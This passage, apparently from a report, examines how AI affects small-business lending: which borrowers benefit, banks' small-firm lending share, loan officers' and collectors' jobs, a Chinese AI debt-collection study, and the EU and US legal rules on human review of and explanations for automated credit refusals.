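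Bryan and colleagues found no significant differences in who benefited from larger loans when they used only business performance and demographic facts. A model limited to these data, which lenders usually collect, would therefore not have identified the owners who would benefit. Differences appeared when the researchers used cognitive tests and 50 psychometric questions about the owner. Choosing owners with these data, instead of lending to everyone the lender considered suitable, would raise the effect of the larger loans on monthly profit by about 46 percentage points, or roughly 7 million pounds (400,000 dollars) a month across 1,000 businesses.

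Owners could learn which answers lead to a larger loan, and Bryan and colleagues say it is unclear how easily they could manipulate the test. The lender may also have little reason to use it. If two owners repay the same loan at the same interest rate, the lender earns the same from both, even if one business has grown by half and the other has shrunk by half. A model trained to predict repayment would rate those two owners equally, and an officer whose bonus depended on repayment would have no reason to tell them apart.

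### Less of the bank's money for small firms

The experiments compare businesses that have already applied to a lender, but adopting AI may also change the share of a bank's lending that goes to small firms. In *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending*, a 2026 letter for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Spiegel and three colleagues report that American banks that use AI more intensively devote a smaller share of their lending to small businesses.

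*Bank AI use was linked to a smaller share of small-business lending* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that small-business and farm loans made up 12 percent of lending at banks with above-average AI use and 21 percent at other banks. The researchers measured AI use by the share of job advertisements in which a bank asked for AI skills, and matched the advertisements to the accounts of 1,006 banks for 2021 to 2025. Bank size does not explain the whole gap, since the shares among small banks were 13.3 and 21.4 percent.

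Spiegel suggests that AI is better at processing hard information, such as financial statements, than the soft information that many small-business loans depend on. If AI makes it cheaper to assess a large company with audited accounts but not a grocer with only loose receipts, the bank has a reason to favour the large company. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

The banks that advertised for AI staff may already have differed from other banks. A bank with complicated loans to large companies has more reason to hire AI specialists, and it would have a low share of small-business loans even without them. The banks that used more AI also had slightly more problem loans and a return on assets about 0.38 percentage points higher, but AI may not have caused either difference.

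Small firms' share of a bank's lending can also fall while they borrow as much as before. Suppose a bank lends 21 million dollars to small firms and farms and 79 million to everyone else. If its other lending grows to 154 million, the share for small firms and farms drops from 21 to 12 percent, even though they still borrow 21 million.

Job advertisements are an uneven measure of AI use. By the end of 2025, AI-related jobs made up 8.86 percent of advertisements at large banks, 4.48 percent at medium-sized banks and 1.15 percent at small ones. Nordqvist reports that 84 percent of the small banks had never advertised for AI staff, but points out that a bank can buy software without hiring anyone to build it. Some banks classed as low users may therefore score every application with a vendor's model. The small banks classed as high users were also unusual, since so few small banks had ever advertised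 for AI staff.

A job advertisement for AI skills also does not show what the new employee will do. Someone hired to detect card fraud counts the same as someone hired to build a model for business loans, although only the second is likely to affect the grocer's application.

Earlier evidence suggests that AI can increase credit for some small firms. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* found that banks with more AI lent more to distant small firms and fewer of those borrowers defaulted. The increase in lending was greater in poorer areas and in places with fewer banks. Other software and hardware did not have similar effects, so higher technology spending alone does not explain the result.

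Both findings can be true. AI may help a bank lend to a well-documented shop 200 miles away while the bank becomes less willing to lend to a nearby shop that deals mostly in cash. The bank might also lend more to small firms in total while its lending to large companies grows even faster. To check whether this happens, researchers would need to follow each bank's applications, refusals and loan amounts before and after it began using AI for business lending, including AI bought from a vendor.

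## What happens to lending jobs and field staff

The number of lending jobs depends on how many loans a lender makes as well as on which tasks its software can do. If AI leads a bank to lend more of its money to large companies, the bank will need fewer small-business loan officers even if software does none of their work. If AI makes small loans cheap enough for a bank to offer many more of them, the bank may need more officers even though each loan takes less of their time.

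### Ten hours or six

A lending job is a bundle of tasks, and AI can take over some of them while leaving the others as they were. The labour a lender needs is

total hours = number of loans × hours per loan

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a year and spends ten hours on each. If AI cuts that to six, the same loans take 6,000 hours instead of 10,000. The lender would have to make about 1,667 loans, or two-thirds more, to keep total hours the same. If AI cut the time to two hours, it would have to make five times as many.

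Lower prices alone are unlikely to bring in two-thirds more borrowers. If an hour of staff time costs 50 dollars, the four hours saved are worth 200 dollars, or only 1 percent of the grocer's 20,000-dollar loan. But the saving also lets the lender accept applicants it used to turn away. If loan terms stay the same, the highest default probability the lender can accept on the grocer's loan rises from 10.7 to 12.1 percent, and the smallest loan worth making drops from 5,000 to 3,000 dollars. Most of the new business would probably come from these small loans.

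The total also doesn't show the shift between kinds of work. The table shows the case where AI speeds up only the paperwork and the decision, and volume rises by 30 percent.

| Work | Hours per loan before | Hours per loan after | Total for 1,000 loans before | Total for 1,300 loans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding clients, visiting, monitoring, collecting | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4,500 | 5,850 |
| Gathering documents, analysis, memo, decision | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5,500 | 1,950 |
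| All work | 10 | 6 | 10,000 | 7,800 |

This lender needs 22 percent fewer hours overall, but 30 percent more hours of contact with borrowers. If one person does everything at a small bank, that person spends more of the week with borrowers. A large bank with separate departments cuts credit analysts' jobs and hires more loan officers.

Fewer hours per loan need not mean fewer staff, since a lender can use the time saved to make longer visits or shorten the queue. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, point out that smartphones probably changed the tasks in many jobs, but that few workers are likely to have lost their jobs as a result.

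### Loan officers hold steady, analysts decline

The United States had about 283,000 loan officers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guide *Loan Officers*. The Bureau expects 286,000 in 2035, a rise of about 1 percent, and says that branch closures and better loan-processing technology will slow growth. It projects a rise of 3.5 percent for all jobs in its *Employment Projections* (2026).

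O\*NET's *Browse by Industry*, a page in an American database of occupations, lists the Bureau's projections for related jobs. The projected openings include those left by people who retire or change occupation, so even a shrinking occupation has some.

| Occupation | Expected change in jobs, 2025–35 | Average openings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | Slower growth than average | 17,100 |
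| Credit analysts | Decline | 3,100 |
| Loan interviewers and clerks | Decline | 10,500 |
| Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks | Decline | 900 |
| Bill and account collectors | Decline | 11,200 |
| Financial risk specialists | Much faster growth than average | 4,800 |

Office tasks are shrinking while the job that includes meeting clients roughly holds steady, much as in the worked example. Collectors are an exception, because they also deal with borrowers. The figures include mortgages and consumer loans, so they are only a rough guide to small-business lending.

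Machovec and colleagues expect fewer credit analysts because the job is to condense a borrower's finances into a rating or a report, and AI is good at condensing large amounts of data. The Bureau projected that the number of analysts would fall 3.9 percent between 2023 and 2033, from 73,700 to 70,800. O\*NET's *Credit Analysts* gives the number for 2024 as 67,800, already lower than the Bureau's projection for 2033. Survey error may account for some of that drop, and one year is too short to establish a trend, but the difference shows that the exact percentages deserve little weight.

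The Bureau states that it handles AI by extending past relationships into the future and assuming that technology will progress about as fast as it has before. It departs from the historical trend only when the evidence is convincing. Around 2004, for instance, it projected a 23.6 percent fall in jobs for photographic process workers because digital cameras were already replacing film. Those jobs actually fell by about two-thirds over the decade. The Bureau made no such adjustment for truck drivers in the 2010s, and their numbers grew.

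In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, an August 2026 factsheet, the Bureau acknowledges that AI may speed up technological progress beyond its historical rate. The projected 1 percent growth for loan officers therefore depends on AI spreading through lending at the pace of earlier software. If it spreads faster, the projection is probably too high.

The Bureau now also sorts occupations by their exposure to AI, from low to very high. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, high exposure does not predict job losses, and the categories do not separate work AI replaces from work it assists. They also treat each task as independent, but lending tasks depend on each other. If an officer must visit every shop before the lender can decide, writing the memo in a minute with AI does not let the officer handle many more shops.

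### Layoffs, hiring freezes and interest rates

In October 2026 Barclays announced that it would cut 5,000 jobs worldwide, about 5 percent of its workforce, as it expanded its use of AI. It had already cut 1,000 of them. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports that 60 percent of the cuts would fall on support functions, where the bank expected to need fewer software developers. The announcement gives no sign that Barclays was replacing the people who lend to small firms.

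Other announcements are similarly hard to connect to lending. Chime, a digital consumer lender, cited AI when it cut a tenth of its staff in July 2026. Adams writes in *The lessons Chime and Visa's layoffs have for banks* (2026) that bots usually do not replace workers directly, but that AI changes how customers reach financial products, which makes some work less necessary. The head of Block, whose Square business lends to small merchants, also named AI as a driving force behind layoffs. But Tania Babina, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, says in Pizzolato's *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?* (2026) that there is no systematic evidence of AI taking jobs.

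The reasons employers announce for job cuts are weak evidence of the actual causes. By September 2026, employers had cited AI in 21 percent of the year's announced American job cuts, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Cameron reports. But an employer that hired too many people, or whose sales have fallen, may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient.

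Lenders can also reduce staff without announcing layoffs. Crosman (2026), in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs*, reports that banks are freezing hiring in some areas as they deploy AI. The Bureau's figures imply that about 6 percent of American loan officers leave the occupation each year. If lenders hired no replacements, more than a quarter of the jobs would disappear in five years without any layoffs.

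Measured employment gives firmer evidence of decline in one clerical occupation. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, found in the Bureau's data that the number of credit authorizers, checkers and clerks fell 26.2 percent between May 2022 and May 2025, the steepest drop among the 18 occupations it compared. These workers check applicants' records and authorise credit, tasks that software has done for years.

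But during those three years, the Federal Reserve also raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5 percent in 2023, which reduced demand for loans, especially mortgages. Lenders would have needed fewer clerks even with their old software. Branch closures also reduce staff numbers, though banks close branches partly because of online banking.

Output per worker can help separate these causes. Suppose a lender has 100 officers and receives 10,000 applications a year. If high interest rates cut applications to 8,000 and the lender keeps 80 officers, each still handles 100. If applications stay at 10,000 and 80 officers handle them all, each handles 125, which suggests that technology or heavier workloads explain the cut. Public announcements rarely include both the number of applications and the number of officers.

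Growth can distort the comparison in the opposite direction, by making AI appear to increase hiring. *The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too* (Crosman, 2026) describes analyses in which the companies that deployed AI most were also recruiting more people. AI may have helped those companies expand, but a company that is already expanding has both the money to buy AI and a reason to hire.

### The group meeting

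Automating lending decisions saves less labour in microfinance, because field staff spend much of their time on visits, group meetings and collection. Rigol and Roth studied one of Chile's largest microfinance lenders, which had more than 120,000 borrowers. Most belonged to groups of about 22 people who guaranteed one another's loans, and if any member defaulted, nobody in the group could renew a loan.

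The lender had 243 officers for these group loans. Dividing the borrowers evenly gives each officer roughly 490 people, or 22 groups, though a minority of borrowers had individual loans with other officers. Members repaid every week or two. An officer who met each group once a fortnight would attend 11 meetings a week, even if a model approved every renewal instantly.

The time AI saves limits how much an officer's caseload can grow. If assessing applications takes 20 percent of an officer's time and AI does all of it, the officer can handle at most 25 percent more clients (1/0.8). To double the caseload, the lender would have to halve the officer's work per client by replacing meetings with phone payments, or visits with transaction data. Officers would then have fewer chances to notice that a borrower has closed their shop.

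Digitisation does not always end in-person visits, even where staff have an alternative. Koefer's *Cutting Through the AI Hype* describes a European microfinance lender whose managers felt market pressure to adopt AI assessments and process loans faster. Among nearly 2,600 applications, evaluators often skipped the standard video call and met applicants in person, particularly those over 50 or from migrant backgrounds, even when the AI rated the risk as low. These meetings led to fewer approvals. In interviews, evaluators said that some applicants needed training and guidance first, and that they wanted to keep people from taking on too much debt. The evaluators may have been right, but the same pattern would appear if they had held those applicants to a higher standard, and Koefer does not report repayment results that would show which explanation is correct.

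Evidence on staff numbers after digitisation is thin and mostly comes from single companies. The Zhejiang lender stopped using loan officers and later hired some again, while MYbank approves loans without them. A large Chinese consumer lender introduced AI debt collectors in 2018 and still had more than 2,000 human callers several years later. None of these cases shows how many people the company would have employed without AI.

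### When the debt collector is a machine

The best evidence on whether AI can collect debts comes from that consumer lender. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the lender's calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, using data from April 2021 to December 2023. The AI understood speech, chose its replies from a script and spoke in a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognise as a machine's. It stated the debt, warned of the consequences of not paying and asked for a promise to pay.

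Each month the company randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts owed by borrowers who were late for the second time. It assigned half of these to human callers from the start. The AI called the borrowers in the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and humans took over on the sixth. Choi and colleagues measured the value of repayments as a share of the amount overdue.

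| Days after the due date | Shortfall when AI made the first calls |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 percentage points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

Human callers recovered most of the shortfall in repayments within days, but never all of it. The lasting loss would be about 7 dollars on a 1,000-dollar instalment. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 payments.

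Other weak starts did not have this lasting effect. Borrowers who were first contacted on a weekend or assigned to a junior caller paid less at first but caught up within about three days. But even the junior callers were much better than the AI, so Choi and colleagues cannot rule out that an equally ineffective human would have done the same damage.

The company left nearly all borrowers who owed 300 yuan (42 dollars) or less to the AI and moved slightly larger debts to humans by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues compared debts on either side of that limit and found that the AI's shortfall reached 9 points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year.

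Promises are part of the explanation. In the first call that a borrower answered, the AI was 21 percentage points less likely than a human to obtain a promise to pay. Borrowers who promised a human were also 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised the AI. People may feel less obliged to a machine, or less embarrassed in front of one. The AI's calls were also about half a minute shorter, which suggests that it handled complicated situations badly.

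Human callers also had an advantage from a harsher tactic, because they more often rang the borrower's parents or colleagues. In April 2022 the company stopped all such calls in the first days of collection, and the AI's shortfall by the fourth day was afterwards 9.4 points, down from 13.3. A lender that values human collectors for their results should check how much those results depend on pressuring relatives and colleagues.

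The company upgraded the AI five times, so Choi and colleagues could study how a better AI affected human callers' work. The largest upgrade raised collections in the first five days by 3 percentage points. Human callers then collected about 2 points less on the sixth day because the easy cases were already gone, so the total barely changed. In this job, the AI replaced some human work without making the remaining callers more productive.

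Accounting for wages narrows the gap between the AI and human callers. A human caller earned around 5,000 yuan (700 dollars) a month, and once Choi and colleagues subtracted pay, the AI did about as well as humans on small debts in the long run. It still did worse when they gave larger debts more weight. The calculation leaves out the costs of recruitment, management and building the AI. In a country with higher wages, the AI would compare better.

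It is uncertain how far this applies to the grocer. The borrowers were consumers with an average age of 27, and most had never met anyone from the company. A microfinance client who misses a payment may have to face an officer who visits every fortnight, so replacing that officer could cost the lender more. But the scripted AI of 2023 is out of date. Language models can hold a much more flexible conversation, though *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that they conceded too much compared with human negotiators. That weakness may be easier to fix than a borrower's feeling that a promise to a machine does not count. Choi and colleagues also suggest that if AI voices become indistinguishable from human ones, borrowers may assume that every caller is a machine and cooperate less with human callers.

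A lender can also use AI to direct human callers instead of replacing them. In *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, a registered trial with 7,839 borrowers, the same human team made all the calls, and only the choice of whom to call varied. Choi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Zhou (2024) in which borrowers repaid more when an algorithm chose whom to call than when collection officers did. The officers no longer made that choice but still made the calls, which they did better than the machine.

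### Officers who keep their best clients

Field staff learn a lot about their clients, but the lender benefits only if they pass it on. Rigol and Roth (2023) found in *Loan Officers Impede Graduation from Microcredit* that officers at a Chilean lender withheld information about their most promising borrowers.

The lender's group loans averaged 860 dollars. Borrowers who outgrew them could move to individual loans averaging 3,625 dollars, which separate officers managed. The lender relied partly on the group-loan officers to recommend candidates. But about a quarter of those officers' pay was a bonus that depended on how many borrowers they had and how few of them defaulted. An officer who recommended an excellent client lost that client, and had to find a replacement if the group shrank below 18.

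In March 2019 the lender reduced the penalty by letting a client who moved to a larger loan count towards the officer's bonus for another six months. The lender changed everyone's pay at once, so the researchers randomised the timing of a survey instead. Five days before the announcement, some officers named the clients they would recommend, and others did so two days after it. Officers could not learn much about a client in a week, so any difference between the groups had to come from what they were willing to reveal. A month later the lender added a reward for recommending clients who went on to repay a larger loan, and surveyed the officers again.

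The two changes produced several hundred new recommendations, an increase of 11 percent. The new candidates were also better, because officers had previously chosen not to recommend their best clients. Among borrowers who received larger loans, those whom officers recommended after the changes defaulted less than half as often, and their profits grew about twice as much.

The first change saved an officer only about 6 dollars per client on average, or 0.5 percent of pay. An officer who expects AI to take over the job has far more to lose. If the lender asks that officer to help train a model by writing down what makes a client trustworthy, the officer has a reason to leave out the most useful parts. This is an inference, because Rigol and Roth did not study AI, but the kind of incentive is the same.

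Their results also strengthen the case for using a model. The clients whom officers had held back had better repayment records on their group loans. The lender already had these records, so a model could have found some of those clients without asking anyone. A lender could use a model to list likely candidates and, if officers had not recommended someone on the list, ask them why.

The problem is common. Rigol and Roth surveyed 46 microfinance lenders in Latin America, India, the Middle East and North Africa. Two-thirds offered larger loans to successful clients, and 48 percent of those lenders had the same combination of separate officers, portfolio bonuses and no reward for letting a client go.

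### A trial in 80 Ugandan branches

A trial at a commercial bank in Uganda may soon show how AI affects the work of loan officers outside rich countries. In *Generative AI and Productivity in the Global South*, Castro (2026) registers a plan to give a generative AI tool to half of 80 branches from September 2026 to December 2027. The researchers match the branches into 40 similar pairs, and a computer picks one branch from each pair to receive the tool. The tool helps officers analyse loan applications, drawing on the bank's policies, manuals, product data and past matches between clients and products. It also draws on employees' knowledge, so its quality may depend on how much they choose to share.

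The main outcomes are officers' productivity and the mix and performance of the bank's loans. Together they could test both parts of the task view. If officers with the tool process more applications per week, hours per loan have fallen. If their branches also make more loans, or more small ones, some of the saved time has gone into new lending.

The trial's registration lists no outcome for staffing. A bank is unlikely to reorganise its workforce during a trial, but it could cut jobs in 2028 because the tool worked. Even a rise in lending at the branches with the tool might come from clients who would otherwise have gone to another branch or bank. The researchers could still learn something about jobs by recording each branch's officers, vacancies and working hours. The trial compares officers with the tool to officers without it, so it cannot show what would happen if the bank let a model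 decide alone.

A companion trial, *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, covers the 40 branches that receive the tool first. Half of them also get a facilitator, a colleague who encourages others to use the tool and fixes problems with it. If officers use the tool well only where they have such help, the bank will have to spend some of the saved hours providing it.

### Learning the job without routine files

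New lending staff have usually learned by handling simple applications under supervision, but these are the applications that lenders find easiest to automate. In *When AI does entry-level work, how do rookies learn the ropes?* (Crosman, 2026), Carissa Robb, a consultant and former TD Bank executive, says companies need new ways to combine apprenticeships with AI for their newest employees.

Practice improves some lending skills more than others. At the Chinese consumer lender, callers with no more than four months' experience collected 1.1 percentage points less on the first day than senior callers, and those in their first month did worst. But experience did not stop the officers in Liu's study from overreacting to alarming figures. A lender may therefore lose little if trainees never learn to score a file by eye, but much more if they never learn to question a borrower.

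Routing takes the ordinary cases away from trainees. A trainee who sees only applicants with a default probability between 8.3 and 25 percent sees only doubtful files. They may never learn what a healthy grocer's accounts look like, and so may not recognise what is odd about a weak grocer's. Later, as a senior officer, they will be expected to notice when the model has misjudged a whole class of businesses.

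Reviewing old files can replace part of that experience. A trainee can judge a past application without seeing the outcome, then learn immediately whether the borrower repaid, instead of waiting a year. At ten minutes each, 200 files take less than a week. The lender can choose a realistic mixture of safe and risky borrowers and include cases the model got wrong. But the lender has no outcomes for the applicants it refused, so trainees learn more about bad approvals than about wrong rejections.

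A trainee cannot learn from files how to ask a grocer why takings fell in March, or how to tell whether the goods in a full stockroom are borrowed. The trainee has to accompany an experienced officer. At 50 dollars an hour, bringing a trainee on a two-hour visit adds 100 dollars to the cost of the loan, half of what AI saved in the earlier example. The lender may still decline to pay, because a trained officer can leave for a competitor that spent nothing on training.

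## What the law requires of the human

A lender deciding whether to pay for an officer's training also needs to know whether the law requires it to keep officers. As of December 2026, most lenders may let software refuse a business loan, but some borrowers can then insist that a person review the case. In the European Union, that right depends mainly on whether the borrower is an individual or a company. American federal law gives neither one that right and deals mainly with the reasons for the refusal.

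### When a business counts as a person

The EU's AI Act permits AI in lending but classifies certain uses as high-risk and attaches duties to them. One such use is evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establishing their credit score. Natural persons include a grocer who trades in their own name, but not a limited company that owns the same shop.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) complicate this division. They count sole traders as natural persons even in their commercial activity. But a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business is not high-risk if it uses only business data. Nor is a system that scores an owner who personally backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit.

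The exception for business data will be hard to apply to the smallest firms. A sole trader's bank account may show school fees as well as supplier payments, and the lender may also check the owner's personal credit record. A lender that uses either is presumably assessing the person, but one that uses only card takings and supplier invoices may not be, even though a refusal affects the owner in the same way. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not settle the matter even in their final form because, as they state, they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

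In the European Commission's reading, a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so a lender cannot avoid that category by adding an officer. Systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile people. In one of the Commission's examples from public benefits, a tool that summarises medical reports is exempt if a case handler must check the information before deciding. In another, a chatbot that gives the case handler legal answers tailored to the applicant is high-risk.

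By analogy, software that extracts the rent and expiry date from the grocer's lease is probably exempt, but software that drafts a credit memo recommending refusal probably is not. If the memo tool and the scoring model work together to influence the decision, the Commission would treat them as a single system.

The high-risk category excludes several related tools, including those that detect forged bank statements, value collateral or monitor loans after they are paid out. It also excludes systems that only set interest rates, but a system that assesses creditworthiness and sets the rate in an integrated process is high-risk. The Zhejiang lender's AI, which proposed a decision, an amount and a rate together, would be high-risk if it assessed sole traders in Europe.

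### What the overseer must be able to do

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must let them understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. It must also let them disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and stop the system.

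The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of a deployer, in this case the lender. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's logs, normally for at least six months. It must also tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. According to VDE, a German technology association, banks that use AI for credit checks must also assess its effect on fundamental rights.

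None of this requires an officer to approve each loan. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for credit. A lender that otherwise automates every decision might therefore satisfy Article 14 with a trained supervisor who watches the refusal rates and can reopen individual cases and suspend the model.

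The duty to let people interpret the output affects what lenders show them. A bare yes or no may suit an officer who works only from files, but someone responsible for spotting the model's errors needs more detail. A lender may therefore have to show its overseer more than it shows its officers.

The law also protects loan officers as employees. A lender must inform them and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them at work. AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, or allocates tasks according to their individual behaviour, is high-risk. Software that sent fewer applications to an officer whose accuracy was falling would probably count as high-risk, even if every borrower were a company.

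### A deadline that old models escape

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that providers need in order to comply were late. Until then, the Act's main requirement concerning staff is a general duty on lenders to take measures to support their employees' AI literacy.

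Many models will remain exempt after the deadline, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in service on that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that starts using a scoring model in November 2027 can therefore avoid the oversight duties that a competitor introducing the same model in January 2028 must meet. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

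This gives lenders a reason to avoid changing old models, although a model trained in good years may need rebuilding in a recession. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change of design. The European Commission points banks to the definition of a material change that already applies to the models they use to calculate capital. That helps large banks, which already work with the definition, more than a small online lender that has never had such a model.

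### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Regulation gives the refusal of credit as an example. The Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so lenders must comply with it even if the applicant never invokes it.

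A lender may nevertheless automate the decision if doing so is necessary for entering into a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

Whether an automated decision is necessary for the contract is open to argument, because officers decided on loans long before software did. An online lender can reply that it could not offer an 1,800-dollar loan if it had to pay an officer to assess it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

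The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21) made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score on her. She asked SCHUFA for details, but it would not disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

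The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice also reasoned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's act counted as a decision, because the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency and the lender would not have the information to give one.

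The judgment sets no percentage above which reliance counts as strong. European data protection authorities ask whether the person involved has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. An officer who confirms 99 of every 100 recommended refusals within seconds is unlikely to meet this standard. At the Zhejiang lender, the AI had recommended refusing most of the borrowers the officers approved, so it would be hard to call its recommendation the decision.

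The GDPR protects sole traders more broadly than the AI Act does under the Commission's draft. Information about an identifiable person is still personal data when it concerns that person's business, so a lender could not avoid Article 22 by using only the grocer's invoices. The GDPR does not protect data about companies as such.

Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply a consumer credit directive that gives consumers, but not business borrowers, a further right. Consumers can have a human review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, even if an officer also took part. A grocer can use this right when borrowing for a family holiday, but not when borrowing for a refrigerated cabinet, because that loan is for the business.

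### What a refused applicant can find out

A borrower who wants to contest a refusal first has to know what caused it. The Court of Justice ruled on this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on a credit agency's automated assessment of her.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually used to reach the result, in a form the person can understand. Telling the applicant how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but sending a complicated formula would not. The grocer, for example, could learn that steady spring deposits would have lowered the estimated default probability from 17 percent to below the 14.3 percent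 cut-off.

An agency that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. National law cannot create a blanket exemption from disclosure for trade secrets.

This right concerns solely automated decisions, including scores that count as decisions under SCHUFA. The AI Act also provides for explanations when a person actually makes the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Article 86 right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer group BEUC, argues that the explanation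 must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, and the Digital Omnibus did not amend it. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only in December 2027, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act. A sole trader refused a loan today would therefore struggle to use Article 86.

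### American refusals need reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers business as well as consumer loans and applies to companies as well as people. It prohibits discrimination on grounds including race, sex, religion, national origin and age. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to notify applicants of a refusal and sets out how they can learn the reasons. The procedure depends on the applicant's revenue in its previous financial year.

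| | Revenue of 1 million dollars or less | Revenue above 1 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the refusal | Within 30 days of a complete application, orally or in writing | Within a reasonable time, orally or in writing |
| Reasons | Lender states them or tells the firm of its right to ask | Lender states them if the firm asks in writing |
| Time to ask | 60 days after the notice | 60 days after the notice |

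Lenders may tell the smaller firms about their right to reasons when they apply instead of when they are refused. Trade credit follows the rules for larger firms, whatever the customer's revenue.

The lender must give the grocer specific reasons. It has to name the principal factors, such as a fall in deposits, even if the grocer would not see why they predict default. It cannot just say that the application failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards.

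Under the official commentary on Regulation B, if a lender refuses an application at the scoring stage, the reasons it gives must come from the factors scored. If an officer refuses it after it passes that stage, the reasons must come from the facts the officer actually reviewed. A lender that uses routing therefore needs to record the stage at which each refusal happened. An officer who refuses because of a bad impression also has to identify the facts behind that impression, which is another reason to write them down at the time.

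The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied these requirements to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a model's complexity does not excuse vague reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders against picking the nearest item on a sample form when that item did not reflect the real cause. The Bureau has withdrawn much of its older guidance since 2025, so lenders should check whether it still stands by these circulars before citing them. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies even if the circulars have been withdrawn.

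### Discrimination after the 2026 changes

Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that since 21 July 2026 the CFPB's Regulation B has expressly excluded the "effects test", commonly called disparate impact. Under that test, a neutral rule that harmed a protected group without sufficient justification could be unlawful, even if nobody intended the harm.

If a bank set a minimum business loan of 50,000 dollars, it would probably exclude a larger share of Black-owned firms than of other firms, because Black-owned firms tended to need small loans in the pandemic programme that Howell and colleagues studied. Under the new rule, that difference alone does not breach Regulation B, but setting the minimum in order to exclude those firms would still be unlawful.

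The change affects models more than officers. The Egyptian officers treated men and women differently when they approved weak files more often under a man's name, and American law still forbids that. A model that isn't given the applicant's gender but gives lower scores to applicants in trades where many women work applies the same criteria to everyone. To challenge it, a borrower would now have to show that the lender chose those criteria in order to discriminate.

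Other laws limit the effect of the change. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that state anti-discrimination laws are unchanged and that disparate impact remains a serious risk for residential mortgage lenders under the Fair Housing Act. Business credit not linked to residential property is among the lending most affected by the change. The new rule may not last. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, describes a lawsuit asking a federal court in Washington to annul it.

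Detecting either kind of discrimination requires data on who applied and who was refused. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to collect such data on small businesses, including the race, sex and ethnicity of the main owners. The CFPB narrowed its data-collection rule in May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, the rule now covers only lenders that make at least 1,000 small-business loans a year, up from 100, and only borrowers with revenue of up to $1 million. It also excludes farm loans, merchant cash advances (money repaid from future sales) and loans of $1,000 or less.

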